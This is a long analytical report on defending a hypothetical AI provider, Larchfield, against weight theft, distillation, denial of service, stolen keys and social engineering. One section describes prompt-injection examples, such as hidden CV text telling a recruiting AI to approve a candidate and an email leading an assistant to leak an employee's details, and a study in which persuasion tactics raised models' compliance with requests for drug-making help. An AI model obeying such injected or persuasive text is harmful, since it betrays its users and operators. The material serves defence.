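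An earlier experiment found that it is more useful for staff to report suspicious emails. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Training after a click did not help and may have made people more likely to click again. But employees' reports let the company detect new campaigns quickly, with an acceptable workload, and employees kept reporting throughout the study. Only a few people need to report each email. If 100 of Larchfield's employees receive the same email and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 99 per cent chance of at least one report. The security team can then block the link for everyone else, though the report may come too late for those who have already clicked.

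### Logins, approvals and access rights

Other defences limit the damage when someone believes the lie. Neither of these two experiments tested them, so the argument for them is based mainly on how they work.

Proofpoint recommends passkeys against attacks like TA419's. A passkey is a secret key on the employee's phone or computer that is tied to the address of one website. At login, the site sends a random number and the device signs it with the key. On a fake site, the address doesn't match, so the device does not offer the key, however convincing the page looks. The employee also has no code to type in or read out to a false caller over the phone.

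Passkeys protect only the login. Saayman installed a program that gave the attackers control of his machine, and a passkey cannot stop attackers from using an account that is already logged in on a computer they control. Nor does it protect against a fraudulent hire, whose login is genuine. A company can also undo the benefit by letting its help desk replace a lost passkey for anyone who phones with a convincing story.

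Two-person approval stops a fraudulent hire or a dishonest insider who acts alone, but it is weaker against an attacker with a convincing story. Suppose the story convinces one employee in ten. If two people have to approve the transfer of Larchfield's weights and each checks the request independently, the attacker succeeds once in 100 attempts. If the second person instead accepts the first one's judgment half the time, the attacker succeeds 5.5 times in 100. The second approver should therefore contact the person who supposedly made the request, using a phone number from the company's own records.

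How much an intruder can gain from any one deception depends on how narrowly access rights are set. Material Security looked at the files of four companies where suspected false applicants had recently reached onboarding. One had about 15 million files of source code and 130,000 with bank details, and almost nobody but their owners could open them. Another had around 400,000 files with Social Security numbers, 68 per cent of which were open to every account in the company or to anyone with a link. According to Help Net Security, a new employee there would have needed only a login. Material Security measured what an intruder could have read, not what anyone took. Even so, the difference between companies was much larger than the difference training made between employees in San Diego.

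### When a model reads the message

An attacker might write to Larchfield's help desk, claim to be an engineer who has lost their phone, and ask for a new password. If a person reads the message and complies, this is plainly social engineering. If Larchfield runs the help desk with a language model that can reset passwords, the attacker can send the same message.

An attacker can use words against a model in two ways. In persuasion, the attacker talks to the model directly and tries to get it to break its rules. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for someone else. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who attacks the AI system a recruiter uses by adding invisible text to a CV that tells the system to approve it.

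#### The case for calling it social engineering

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why. Early attacks gave the model an order, but newer models often ignore such orders, so attackers have turned to plausible stories. In one example from 2025, an email posed as a follow-up to a work meeting and claimed that the recipient's AI assistant had permission to send an employee's details to an outside address. It worked half the time in tests. OpenAI adds that filters usually miss such messages, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

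Experiments also provide evidence that models respond to the tactics that work on people. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) in 126,000 conversations, asking for help making regulated drugs with and without one of seven principles of persuasion from social psychology. Each principle had its own control prompts of similar length and tone, so the compliance rates without persuasion also differ between principles.

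| Principle | Compliance without it (%) | Compliance with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47 | 83 |
| Unity | 23 | 45 |
| Social proof | 57 | 76 |
| Authority | 25 | 35 |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 |
| All seven | 35.3 | 51.3 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learned these patterns from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments. Training that rewards polite and cooperative answers may strengthen the effect.

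Without the commitment principle, the average increase falls from 16 points to about 12. Commitment is also the principle whose effect seems most likely to have another explanation, because a language model tends to continue a conversation the way it began, which may have little to do with a person's wish to be consistent. But the other six principles raised compliance too, so the resemblance to human behaviour does not depend on commitment alone. The researchers also chose drugs for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the effect could be much smaller for requests that a model almost always refuses.

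#### The case against

The simplest objection to calling prompt injection social engineering is that no person is deceived. When the hidden text in a CV takes effect, the recruiter has not read it. Perfectly sceptical staff would not have prevented this, so under the test used here the route is not people. It is not any of the other four routes either. A model that followed instructions only from its user and its operator would have stopped the attack, so prompt injection needs its own route, the model's input. That safeguard would not stop persuasion, where the attacker is the user, because stopping persuasion would take a model that nobody could talk out of its rules.

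David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, raises the deeper objection that a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, with nothing inside it to enforce a boundary between the instructions and the text. He therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older term for a program that can be made to use its special privileges for someone who lacks them. A person can be fooled about who sent an email, but normally knows that an applicant's CV is not an instruction from their employer.

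According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The Decoder raised a similar objection to this comparison, calling it misleading. OpenAI may well be right that both problems will last, but they would last for different reasons. People will always have to trust some strangers, whereas the weakness of language models comes from how current models process text, and a different design might not have it.

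### What the label changes

One important defence is largely the same whatever the attack is called. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so a separate system caps the refunds. David C rejects the comparison with ordinary code injection and gives much the same advice, which is to use fixed, non-AI safeguards to limit what the model can do. Both accept that some attacks will succeed.

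They differ on how strict those limits should be. OpenAI recommends applying the controls that a human employee would face in the same position. David C cites a stricter rule, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Companies don't apply this rule to employees. An engineer at Larchfield who opens a stranger's email keeps access to the company's files, because the engineer can read the email without obeying it. A model may not be able to, so the stricter rule seems better for a model with access to anything valuable. It also makes the model less useful, since an assistant that loses access to the user's calendar whenever it reads an outside email cannot arrange a meeting.

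The label also affects what a provider expects from training. The San Diego study gives little reason to expect much from training staff. Training a model is more promising because a developer can give every customer the improved version. OpenAI reports that most attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT send out secrets fail because of the model's safety training, though it gives no figure. But identical copies also help attackers, since a text that works on one copy will probably work on the others, whereas a story that fools one engineer may not fool another.

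Calling the problem "injection" can mislead in the opposite way. The name recalls SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent that completely by sending commands and data separately. Someone who expects an equally complete fix for prompt injection may give a model more access than is safe.

Some remedies rely on the user's judgment. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, OpenAI may show the user that information and ask for confirmation. If the injected text has led the model to give a plausible but false reason for sending it, and the user believes it and agrees, the user has been deceived, which is social engineering in the ordinary sense. Clearly showing the data and its destination helps more against this part of the attack than a better-trained model does.

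Given this distinction, a human employee at Larchfield's help desk can keep the power to reset passwords but should have to call the engineer back on a known number first. The chatbot should not have that power. It can pass the request to an ordinary program that resets a password only after the engineer has confirmed the request with a registered device, so deceiving the chatbot is not enough to gain access.

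## How to tell which attack is under way

The perfect-safeguard test can classify an attack once someone knows how it worked, but during the attack the security team has only the traces it leaves, and some attacks leave none. If an attacker talks Larchfield's help desk into resetting an engineer's password, the login records look the same as if the real engineer had asked for the reset.

### What each attack leaves behind

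| Attack | Where traces may appear | When there may be none |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction through queries | Request logs: prompts, settings, accounts, timing | The provider has agreed not to keep the customer's prompts |
| Weight theft | Outgoing data; records of logins and opened files | The copy leaves very slowly, or from a backup that nobody monitors |
| Reading a chip's signals | Hardly anywhere | Nearly always |
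| Altering memory | Hardware error counts; changed weights; strange answers | Error correction is off and few bits flip |
| Denial of service | Queues, overload errors, network traffic | The attack only runs up one customer's bill |
| Social engineering | Staff reports; login and help-desk records | Everyone believes the story |
| Use of a stolen API key | Use per key, senders' addresses, the owner's bill | The thief uses very little |

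A few traces point almost directly to one attack. Recovering the last layer of a language model through log-probabilities took many requests that differed mainly in the biases on single tokens, and few honest programs send requests in that pattern. Distillation is much harder to recognise because each request looks ordinary. The logs may also have gaps, because providers promise some business customers not to keep their prompts and answers, an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic's September report lists abuse of this arrangement as one way researchers linked to "state actors of concern" evade the company's controls.

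A rise in outgoing data is a good sign of theft only when the theft is fast. Larchfield's answers come to about 4 megabytes a second. A thief who copies the weights at 6 megabytes a second raises the total to about 10, which is hard to miss. At 100 kilobytes a second, the rise is 2.5 per cent, probably less than the normal variation from hour to hour. The destination is then a better clue than the amount, since a server that stores weights should hardly ever send data outside the company.

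Hardware errors can also come from memory chips that are old or poorly made. Errors that start and stop with one customer's program suggest Rowhammer more than a worn-out chip. Larchfield can also calculate a checksum of the weights in memory, a short number that changes if any bit does, and compare it with the checksum of the stored file. A mismatch proves that the weights have changed, but not that anyone changed them on purpose.

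After a phishing attack like TA419's, the login records show the right password and a valid code, so the first sign may be an employee's report of a strange message. Someone who measures a chip's radio emissions does not log in and does not have to send a request or cause an error.

The absence of traces is therefore stronger evidence against some attacks than others. If queues are short and errors rare, nobody is successfully flooding the service, but clean records are almost no evidence against a side-channel attack. Intruders can also remove traces. The attackers who took over Jason Saayman's account deleted users' reports about the malicious package. Larchfield should keep a copy of its logs where an intruder on its main servers cannot change them.

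### The indicators in the September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation lists signs that providers can look for in their customers' behaviour. The indicators in the first column of the table come from the advisory and Help Net Security's summary of it. The innocent explanations and further checks are illustrations.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
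| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | A chatbot with users in many time zones | Whether use rises and falls with the users' day or stays flat |
| A new subscription that reaches maximum use at once | A customer who has moved a busy program from another provider | Whether a recently closed account sent the same prompts |
| Coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts | A class of students doing the same exercise | Whether the accounts openly belong to one organisation |
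| Sudden changes in identifying details | A company that has switched to another cloud provider | Whether the kind of request changed on the same day |
| An unusual ratio of subscriptions to API use | A company that has just launched a product built on the API | Whether the product exists and has users |
| One subscription with the traffic of a large company | A programmer who runs several coding agents at once | Whether the requests belong to a few projects or to hundreds |

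One innocent cause can produce three indicators at once, so an account that matches all three is not necessarily three times as suspicious. For example, when a company moves its worldwide chatbot to Larchfield, its account is new, runs at full volume from the first hour and is active around the clock.

The indicators also do not distinguish distillation from other attacks. Someone who subscribes to waste Larchfield's capacity will use the subscription to the maximum from the start, day and night. A stolen key can cause a sudden change in identifying details. The indicators are useful for choosing which accounts to examine, but investigators then have to find out what the requests are for.

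### Why volume alone misleads

Heavy use of an account is an unreliable sign of distillation. A distiller needs many answers, but the reported campaigns differ more than 400-fold in how much each account sent.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts at OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests passed to Claude | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
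| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

The numbers for OpenAI come from Tom's Hardware, and those in Alibaba's first row come from Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The rest come from Anthropic's September report. Most of the published figures are rounded, and the calculation for Zhipu assumes that every exchange went through the 273 accounts. The last column shows averages, so a few accounts may have sent most of the requests. OpenAI counted only the requests that fitted its extraction pattern, and the same users may have sent many others.

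Even so, four requests per user over two days would not stand out anywhere. If Larchfield set an alarm at 500 requests a day, the average account would trigger it in only one of the six rows. The alarm would also go off for the shop whose chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month, or about 3,300 a day, nearly four times as many as an average Alibaba account sent at the peak. A threshold of ten would catch the average account in four of the rows, but Larchfield's accounts can average as many as 86 answers a day, so it would probably also flag a large share of honest customers.

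Distillers can also choose how many requests each account sends. If Alibaba had spread its peak traffic over 25,000 accounts instead of 3,500, each would have sent 120 requests a day instead of 860.

High volume does not show what the answers are for, either. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps. The studio sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or 170,000 a day, more than eight times Xiaomi's daily rate. It also used resellers and throwaway accounts, as distillers do. But it wanted the answers to help it deceive the apps' users, and Anthropic classes the case as fraud, not distillation.

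### Why most flagged accounts are honest

Suppose distillers control 200 of Larchfield's million accounts. Larchfield's detector catches 95 per cent of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 200 | 190 |
| Honest | 999,800 | 4,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,189 |

Only 190 of the 5,189 flagged accounts are hostile, or 3.7 per cent. For every distiller it catches, the detector flags 26 honest customers. In general, if a share *h* of accounts is hostile, and the detector flags a share *s* of hostile accounts and a share *f* of honest ones, the hostile share of the flagged accounts is

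hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

A detector that caught all 200 distillers would raise the hostile share of flagged accounts to only 3.8 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.02 per cent would help much more. The detector would then flag about 200 honest accounts, and nearly half of all flagged accounts would be hostile.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how many distillers there are. During a campaign with 5,000 hostile accounts, the original detector would flag 4,750 of them and 4,975 honest ones, so 49 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A detector that worked well during a large campaign can therefore raise mostly false alarms in a month with few distillers, even if the detector itself is unchanged.

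OpenAI acts against thousands of accounts or more each week, according to OKDIARIO, so a list of about 5,000 is plausible. If Larchfield closed every account on its list without checking further, it would cut off 4,999 honest customers to stop 190 distillers. Checking all the accounts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 865 hours.

### Evidence that links accounts

A second check helps most when honest customers who fail the first rarely fail the second for the same reason. An honest customer may well work all night, but has little reason to share a payment card with dozens of strangers or send the same prompts at the same time as them.

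Suppose Larchfield looks for such links among the 5,189 flagged accounts. It keeps an account on the list only if at least ten others share its payment card or send nearly identical prompts at the same times. If 80 per cent of the flagged distillers and 0.1 per cent of the flagged honest customers meet this condition, 152 distillers and five honest customers remain. Distillers now make up 97 per cent of the list, but 38 others have been removed from it.

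That calculation holds only if the honest accounts are independent of one another, and sometimes they are not. A university may pay for 300 student accounts with one card and set them all the same exercise on the same morning. If the detector flags the whole class, the final list contains 152 distillers and 305 honest customers, so only a third of it is hostile. Larchfield should look for links that customers have concealed, because a university does not hide the connection between its accounts, while a distiller makes its accounts look as if they belong to unrelated people.

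Providers have relied on such links. In February Anthropic described identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. It took these as a sign of load balancing, or spreading one workload over many accounts. OpenAI traced the July campaign beyond the first 4,000 users by looking for related patterns in other users' prompts, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

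If one group of accounts is banned and another takes up the same work soon afterwards, the same operator probably controls both. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, for example, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Links between accounts identify whoever runs them, who may not be the distiller. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because proxy services sell to many customers. Anthropic found one proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. A provider that discovers such a network still has to separate the distillation requests from the rest.

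A provider may also have only part of the evidence. In a campaign aimed at cybersecurity skills, Zhipu had another American company's model solve the problems and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. In Anthropic's logs alone, that could look like a customer grading a large amount of work. The agencies therefore want providers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare their records, including internet addresses, query volumes and timing.

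### A flood that turns out to be extraction

At two in the morning, demand on Larchfield rises within minutes from 700,000 to 1.15 million tokens a second, and customers start to get overload errors. The extra demand comes from 9,000 accounts, most less than a week old, each requesting one very long answer after another. The engineers on duty suspect an attempt to bring the service down, since long answers use up its capacity efficiently.

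The engineers then check what happens to 1,000 rejected prompts. Of these, 960 come back seconds later from a different account, move from account to account until they are answered, and then do not appear again. A second attempt from the same account would mean little, because many programs automatically resend rejected requests.

Somebody is evidently keeping a shared list of prompts that still need answers, which a person who only wanted to overload the service wouldn't need. A reseller might also pass failed requests between its accounts, so the engineers read a sample of the prompts. Nearly all are variations of a few templates that ask for complete solutions to self-contained problems. A distiller needs prompts like these, but a reseller's many customers would be unlikely to all send them. The operator is extracting the model, and the overload is a side effect.

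### An apparent extraction that turns out to be a stolen key

A company that makes accounting software normally sends Larchfield 2,000 requests a day, almost all during office hours. Then its account starts sending another 60,000 a day, with no pause at night. Each new request begins with the same instruction to act as a patient tutor and show each step, followed by a mathematics or programming problem. The company appears to have started collecting training data.

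Both kinds of request use the same API key. The accounting requests still come from the company's own servers at the usual hours, while the tutoring requests come from addresses the company has never used. That suggests someone stole the key, but the company could also have launched a new product in another data centre.

Larchfield asks the company to replace its key, cancels the old one and watches both kinds of request. Within an hour, the accounting requests arrive under the new key, but the tutoring requests keep arriving under the old one and the API rejects them. If the company had been running the tutoring program itself, it would have given that program the new key too.

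The thief could still have been a distiller, since proxy services also use stolen keys. But many of the tutoring requests were misspelled follow-up questions, such as one asking why the tutor had divided by three. They came from pupils using a cheap homework app, which its owner was running at the accounting company's expense. One real stolen key in Anthropic's report stayed in use for about three weeks. In that time, the homework app would have sent 1.26 million requests.

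## Which defences work against which attacks

A defence has to act on the route the attack takes. Cancelling one API key stopped the homework app from using Larchfield's model at the accounting company's expense, but it would have done almost nothing against the distiller, which had 9,000 accounts of its own.

The table rates twelve defences against attacks by each route. "Effective" means the defence, if properly set up, stops most such attacks. "Partial" means it stops some of them or makes them more expensive, and "useless" means it has no effect. In the column for people, a defence also gets credit for limiting what an attacker gains after deceiving someone. The ratings are judgments based on how the defences work and how they performed in tests.

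| Defence | Answers | Stored files and servers | Hardware | Serving capacity | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers | Partial: false accounts cost more | Useless: a thief needs no account | Useless: a probe needs no account | Partial: floods need no account | Useless: the lie goes to staff |
| Request and token limits | Partial: distillers add accounts | Useless: copying a file sends no requests | Useless: a probe sends no requests | Partial: many accounts can still overload it | Useless: a lie needs no requests |
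| Traffic filters, output caps and admission control together | Useless: a patient distiller causes no overload | Useless: theft needs little computing | Useless: leaks continue under any load | Effective: they limit floods and long answers | Useless: staff are outside the queue |
| Hiding log-probabilities and reasoning | Partial: imitation still works | Useless: stolen weights reproduce both | Useless: the signals come from the chip | Useless: hidden tokens still take work | Useless: staff know other secrets |
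| Encrypting stored weights | Useless: the model still answers | Partial: protects backups, not running servers | Useless: chips use decrypted weights | Useless: the load is the same | Partial: the attacker also needs the key |
| Narrow interfaces and two-person approval | Useless: customers use the API | Effective: one stolen password is not enough | Useless: a probe needs no approval | Useless: requests need no approval | Partial: both people may believe the story |
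| Monitored limits on outgoing data | Useless: answers may leave | Effective: gives time to stop a transfer | Partial: slows a program, not a probe | Useless: the work happens inside | Partial: slows a transfer by deceived staff |
| Passkeys for staff | Useless: distillers log in as customers | Partial: software flaws remain | Useless: a probe does not log in | Useless: attackers use customer accounts | Partial: stops fake login pages, not fake updates |
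| Confidential computing | Useless: customers can read the answers | Partial: hides weights from some intruders | Partial: a dishonest operator can tamper | Useless: the load is the same | Partial: a deceived administrator cannot read memory |
| Separate cards with error correction | Useless: the answers are the same | Useless: the files are elsewhere | Partial: stops most neighbours, not probes | Partial: neighbours cannot take capacity | Useless: staff access is the same |
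| Guards and locked server rooms | Useless: customers stay outside | Partial: stops stolen disks, not hackers | Partial: stops outsiders' probes | Useless: requests come by network | Useless: most lies come by message or phone |
| Staff training and reporting | Useless: distillers rarely need staff | Useless: software flaws remain | Useless: signals leak anyway | Useless: overload deceives nobody | Partial: reports help more than lessons |

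The defence is useless in 37 of the 60 pairs of defence and attack, and effective in only three. Identity checks and request limits hinder both distillers and people who overload the service, because both groups usually need accounts. Most defences for files also help after someone has deceived an employee, since the attacker then has to reach the files.

No defence in the table works against both extraction through answers and theft of the stored weights, although Larchfield can lose its model's abilities either way. This is true even of logging, because extraction shows up in the records of requests and theft in the records of opened files, and a company can keep one set without the other.

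### Common mistakes

Encrypting the stored weights does not slow down a customer who copies the model's behaviour, because the running model uses decrypted weights and gives the same answers at the same speed. In the July 2026 version of its ATLAS catalogue, MITRE lists encryption as a defence against "AI Intellectual Property Theft", a loss that can result from either a break-in or extraction, but not against the technique "Extract AI Model". A security team that looks up the loss instead of the technique could wrongly conclude that encryption protects against both break-ins and extraction.

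The term "access control" causes a similar confusion because it covers both the staff who can open the model's files and the customers who can use the model. Strong logins for Larchfield's engineers do not stop a distiller, who never logs in as an engineer. Strong logins for customers would not help much either. They protect honest customers from account thieves, but a distiller would register a passkey for each of its own accounts. OWASP AI Exchange's *2. 使用による脅威*, a Japanese translation of its chapter on threats through use, warns of the reverse mistake, noting that controlling access to a running model does not protect a stored one.

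A request limit that prevents overload can be far above what extraction needs. Suppose Larchfield allows each account 60,000 tokens a minute, enough for 86,400 answers a day at 1,000 tokens each. In 83 minutes, one account could collect 5,000 answers, as many as the Shanghai researchers selected from o1. A rival that wants 10 million answers in 30 days would need only four accounts. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, its average account sent about 1 per cent of the daily requests this limit allows.

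MITRE recommends combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas. The limit per minute protects capacity. A monthly quota of 30,000 answers would force the rival to use as many accounts as a daily limit of 1,000 would, but an honest customer could still use the whole allowance on one busy day. The shop whose chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month would need an exemption.

Confidential computing is meant to hide the weights from whoever operates the machine, but it does not prevent distillation. Customers still receive answers in readable form, and a student model can learn as much from them as before. If Larchfield also used the technology to keep prompts secret from its own staff, distillers would be harder to find, unless a program inside the protected hardware looked for them.

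Inconsistent terminology adds to the problem. *Critical AI Security Guidelines* recommends trusted execution environments, the hardware behind confidential computing, to reduce the risk of "model exfiltration", and refers readers to OWASP for more. But OWASP's AI Exchange uses that term for copying a model through normal use, which this hardware does not prevent.

### What the published catalogues cover

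Many organisations choose defences from published catalogues that match countermeasures with attacks. The table compares the current version of ATLAS with an outline that NIST (2026) published in January for discussion at a workshop.

| Route | ATLAS, July 2026 | NIST outline, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Query limits, identity checks on users, logging | Monitoring, and preventing exfiltration |
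| Stored files and servers | Access control, encryption | Protection of stored information, not yet matched to an attack |
| Hardware | Advice to keep models off customers' devices | Process isolation, not yet matched to an attack |
| Serving capacity | Query limits, identity checks on users | General protection against denial of service, not yet matched to an attack |
| People | Training, deepfake detection | Nothing specific, as NIST assumes that ordinary security measures are in place |

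#### MITRE's ATLAS

ATLAS matches defences to attacks more completely, and MITRE acknowledges the limits of some defences. For example, it notes that query limits may not stop attacks that need few requests, and it advises watching for people who spread requests over many accounts. MITRE also recommends returning less detailed output to prevent extraction, but only for predictive AI. None of the first 35 mitigations in the catalogue specifically covers withholding a language model's log-probabilities, although these exposed the last layer of some of OpenAI's models. None covers attacks that exploit a chip's emissions or flip bits.

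Some of the gaps in ATLAS are deliberate. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE created ATLAS because traditional cybersecurity models, though still essential, do not fully cover the attacks that AI makes possible. A company should therefore use ATLAS alongside an ordinary security catalogue. This is a good reason for ATLAS to cover staff logins only briefly, but a weaker reason to leave out hardware leaks, because disguising the signals from a model's weights is not an ordinary security measure.

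#### NIST's overlays

NIST's project is at a much earlier stage. An overlay is a set of controls selected from NIST's general security catalogue, with added guidance for a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI, including one for AI developers such as Larchfield. It intended to publish the first drafts by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). But the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), listed nothing newer than the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. NIST changed the name that day because a presidential order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

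NIST's outline covers only predictive AI, and NIST describes its list of controls as incomplete. The outline explains eleven controls in detail and matches each with attacks from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. It matches one control, the detection and monitoring of denial of service, with model extraction but not with any attack on availability. The taxonomy includes attacks that waste a model's energy and time, but the outline matches none of the eleven controls with them.

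Another control, least privilege, gives people and programs only the access they need. NIST's catalogue matches it with the poisoning of models and data. Its most obvious benefit to Larchfield would be to make the weights harder to steal, but the catalogue doesn't list this benefit because the taxonomy it is built on leaves out ordinary break-ins.

Combining two documents can make these gaps worse. Kiribuchi and colleagues match Rowhammer with model extraction, the nearest entry in NIST's taxonomy. A company that then looked up extraction in the NIST outline would find denial-of-service monitoring, protection against exfiltration and real-time system monitoring. None of these repairs a flipped bit or stops a hostile program from sharing memory with the model.

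#### OWASP's AI Exchange

The OWASP AI Exchange comes closest to matching defences with attack routes. It includes a "periodic table" of threats and controls, according to its *0. AI Security Overview*. For attacks through a model's input, it lists monitoring, rate limits, access control, detection of unusual inputs or series of inputs, and hiding the model's confidence in its answers.

OWASP also lists protecting the model from theft, because someone with a stolen copy can attack it without facing rate limits, access checks or detection, then use what works against the original. The table of defences does not show this reason. Better protection for the files therefore supports the defences around the API, but only against attackers who would otherwise have stolen the model first, and most distillers neither have nor need a stolen copy.

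### Three kinds of organisation

The right mix of defences depends on who holds the weights and who has physical access to the chips. The table compares Larchfield with an insurer that sorts claims using a model anyone can download, and a company that sells a million cameras with a built-in model.

| Route | Larchfield | Insurer with an open-weight model | Camera maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | High priority: rivals want the behaviour | Low: anyone can download the original | Medium: owners can query it without limit |
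| Stored files and servers | High: the weights are secret | High: the download may be harmful | High: every camera contains the weights |
| Hardware | Low in its own guarded building | Medium: it may share a card with strangers | High: attackers can buy the device |
| Serving capacity | High: customers depend on the service | Medium: an outage delays claims | Low: an owner can slow only one camera |
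| People | High: staff can reach the weights | High: staff can reach claims and cloud accounts | Medium: staff control the original and the updates |

#### The provider of a closed model

Larchfield needs separate budgets for protecting its model's answers and its files, because no defence in the table protects both. To protect the answers, it should check users' identities, set monthly quotas and hide the model's reasoning. Narrow interfaces and a limit on outgoing data are the most effective defences for the files. Confidential computing is worth its cost mainly if Larchfield rents its servers.

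#### The company running an open-weight model

Nobody needs to steal or extract the insurer's original model. If the insurer has trained the model further on its own claims, it needs to protect the new version, including any customer data that version has memorised. Otherwise, its main concern with files is whether the ones it brings in are safe. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. These exploited Pickle, a file format that can run code when someone opens the file.

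Scanning the files helps but is not enough. In a case MITRE describes, the attackers seem to have corrupted their model files on purpose, so that the hostile code ran before loading failed and Hugging Face's scanner missed it. Smith and Ingram recommend checking digital signatures or checksums and testing the model in an isolated environment first. A matching checksum shows only that the file is the one its publisher released, so the insurer still has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

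The insurer could also give away its own version by accident. MITRE reports that the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private registries, which store packaged software, exposed to the internet. They contained more than 1,000 different AI models that anyone could download without logging in, and about 70 per cent of the registries let outsiders change the contents. In another case, a researcher opened accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real organisations. Employees took them for official accounts and asked to join, which gave the researcher full access to any models they uploaded. Encrypting the insurer's own servers would not protect models that its employees uploaded to such an account.

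Request limits protect the insurer less than they protect Larchfield, because attackers can test thousands of hidden instructions on their own copy of the model and send the insurer only the one that works. The insurer should also protect its cloud account, since a thief may use it to run other companies' models. In one such case in ATLAS, the security company Sysdig estimated that unauthorised use of a single Claude 2.x model could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day.

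#### The maker of devices

The camera maker has to assume that some attackers own its product. All one million cameras contain the same weights, so an attacker only needs to extract them from one camera. This is still true if each camera has its own encryption key, which only prevents one camera's key from unlocking another's files. Masking and shuffling the chip's calculations can make the first extraction harder, and replacing the model regularly makes an old copy less useful.

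MITRE advises companies to consider keeping such models in the cloud instead. This would protect the weights from customers with probes, but each camera would then need a connection, and the maker would face Larchfield's capacity problems, since one overloaded service could stop every camera. The cloud is probably a poor choice for a camera that has to react immediately or work without a network.

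The maker should also repeat its tests on the version that it ships. Models for small devices usually go through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the rounding triggered malicious behaviour. Such a model can pass every test at full precision and misbehave only on the device.

### Whether defence in depth makes the categories unimportant

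Defence in depth means building several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. A security engineer could object that a company which does this does not need to categorise attacks. The engineer would argue that the company should protect everything, because attackers combine methods and change them when a defence stops them, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will choose.

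Every route of attack needs some protection, but layers of defence reinforce each other only if an attacker has to get through all of them. An attacker who distils a model by querying it has to deal with identity checks, quotas and hidden model reasoning. That attacker doesn't have to get through file encryption, two-person approval or limits on outgoing data, so adding more defences of that kind would not make distillation harder.

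Spending on the wrong layers can be expensive. Suppose Larchfield expects to lose $50 million if a rival distils its model, with an 80 per cent chance this year, and $500 million if someone steals the weights, with a 20 per cent chance. It can afford four layers of defence, each of which halves the chance of one of these attacks. With *a* layers for answers and *f* layers for files, the expected loss in millions of dollars is

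E = 40 / 2ᵃ + 100 / 2ᶠ

| Layers for answers | Layers for files | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | $46.3 million |
| 1 | 3 | $32.5 million |
| 2 | 2 | $35.0 million |
| 3 | 1 | $55.0 million |
| 4 | 0 | $102.5 million |

Every row has the same budget, but the worst choice leaves Larchfield with more than three times the expected loss of the best. A company that reacts to the news could easily end up in the last row, because the campaigns reported in 2026 involved distillation.

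The first row shows a less obvious danger. If Larchfield puts all four layers around its files and believes that they also stop distillers, it will estimate its expected loss at $8.8 million (140 divided by 16). The real figure is more than five times as high, but Larchfield would see little reason to spend more on defence.

The calculation also supports part of the objection. Larchfield's expected losses are only $2.5 million higher with two layers on each route than with the best split, so the company does not need precise estimates of which attack is likelier. The best split would be different with other losses and probabilities, and real layers are rarely independent. But Larchfield must know which route each layer protects even to split them equally.
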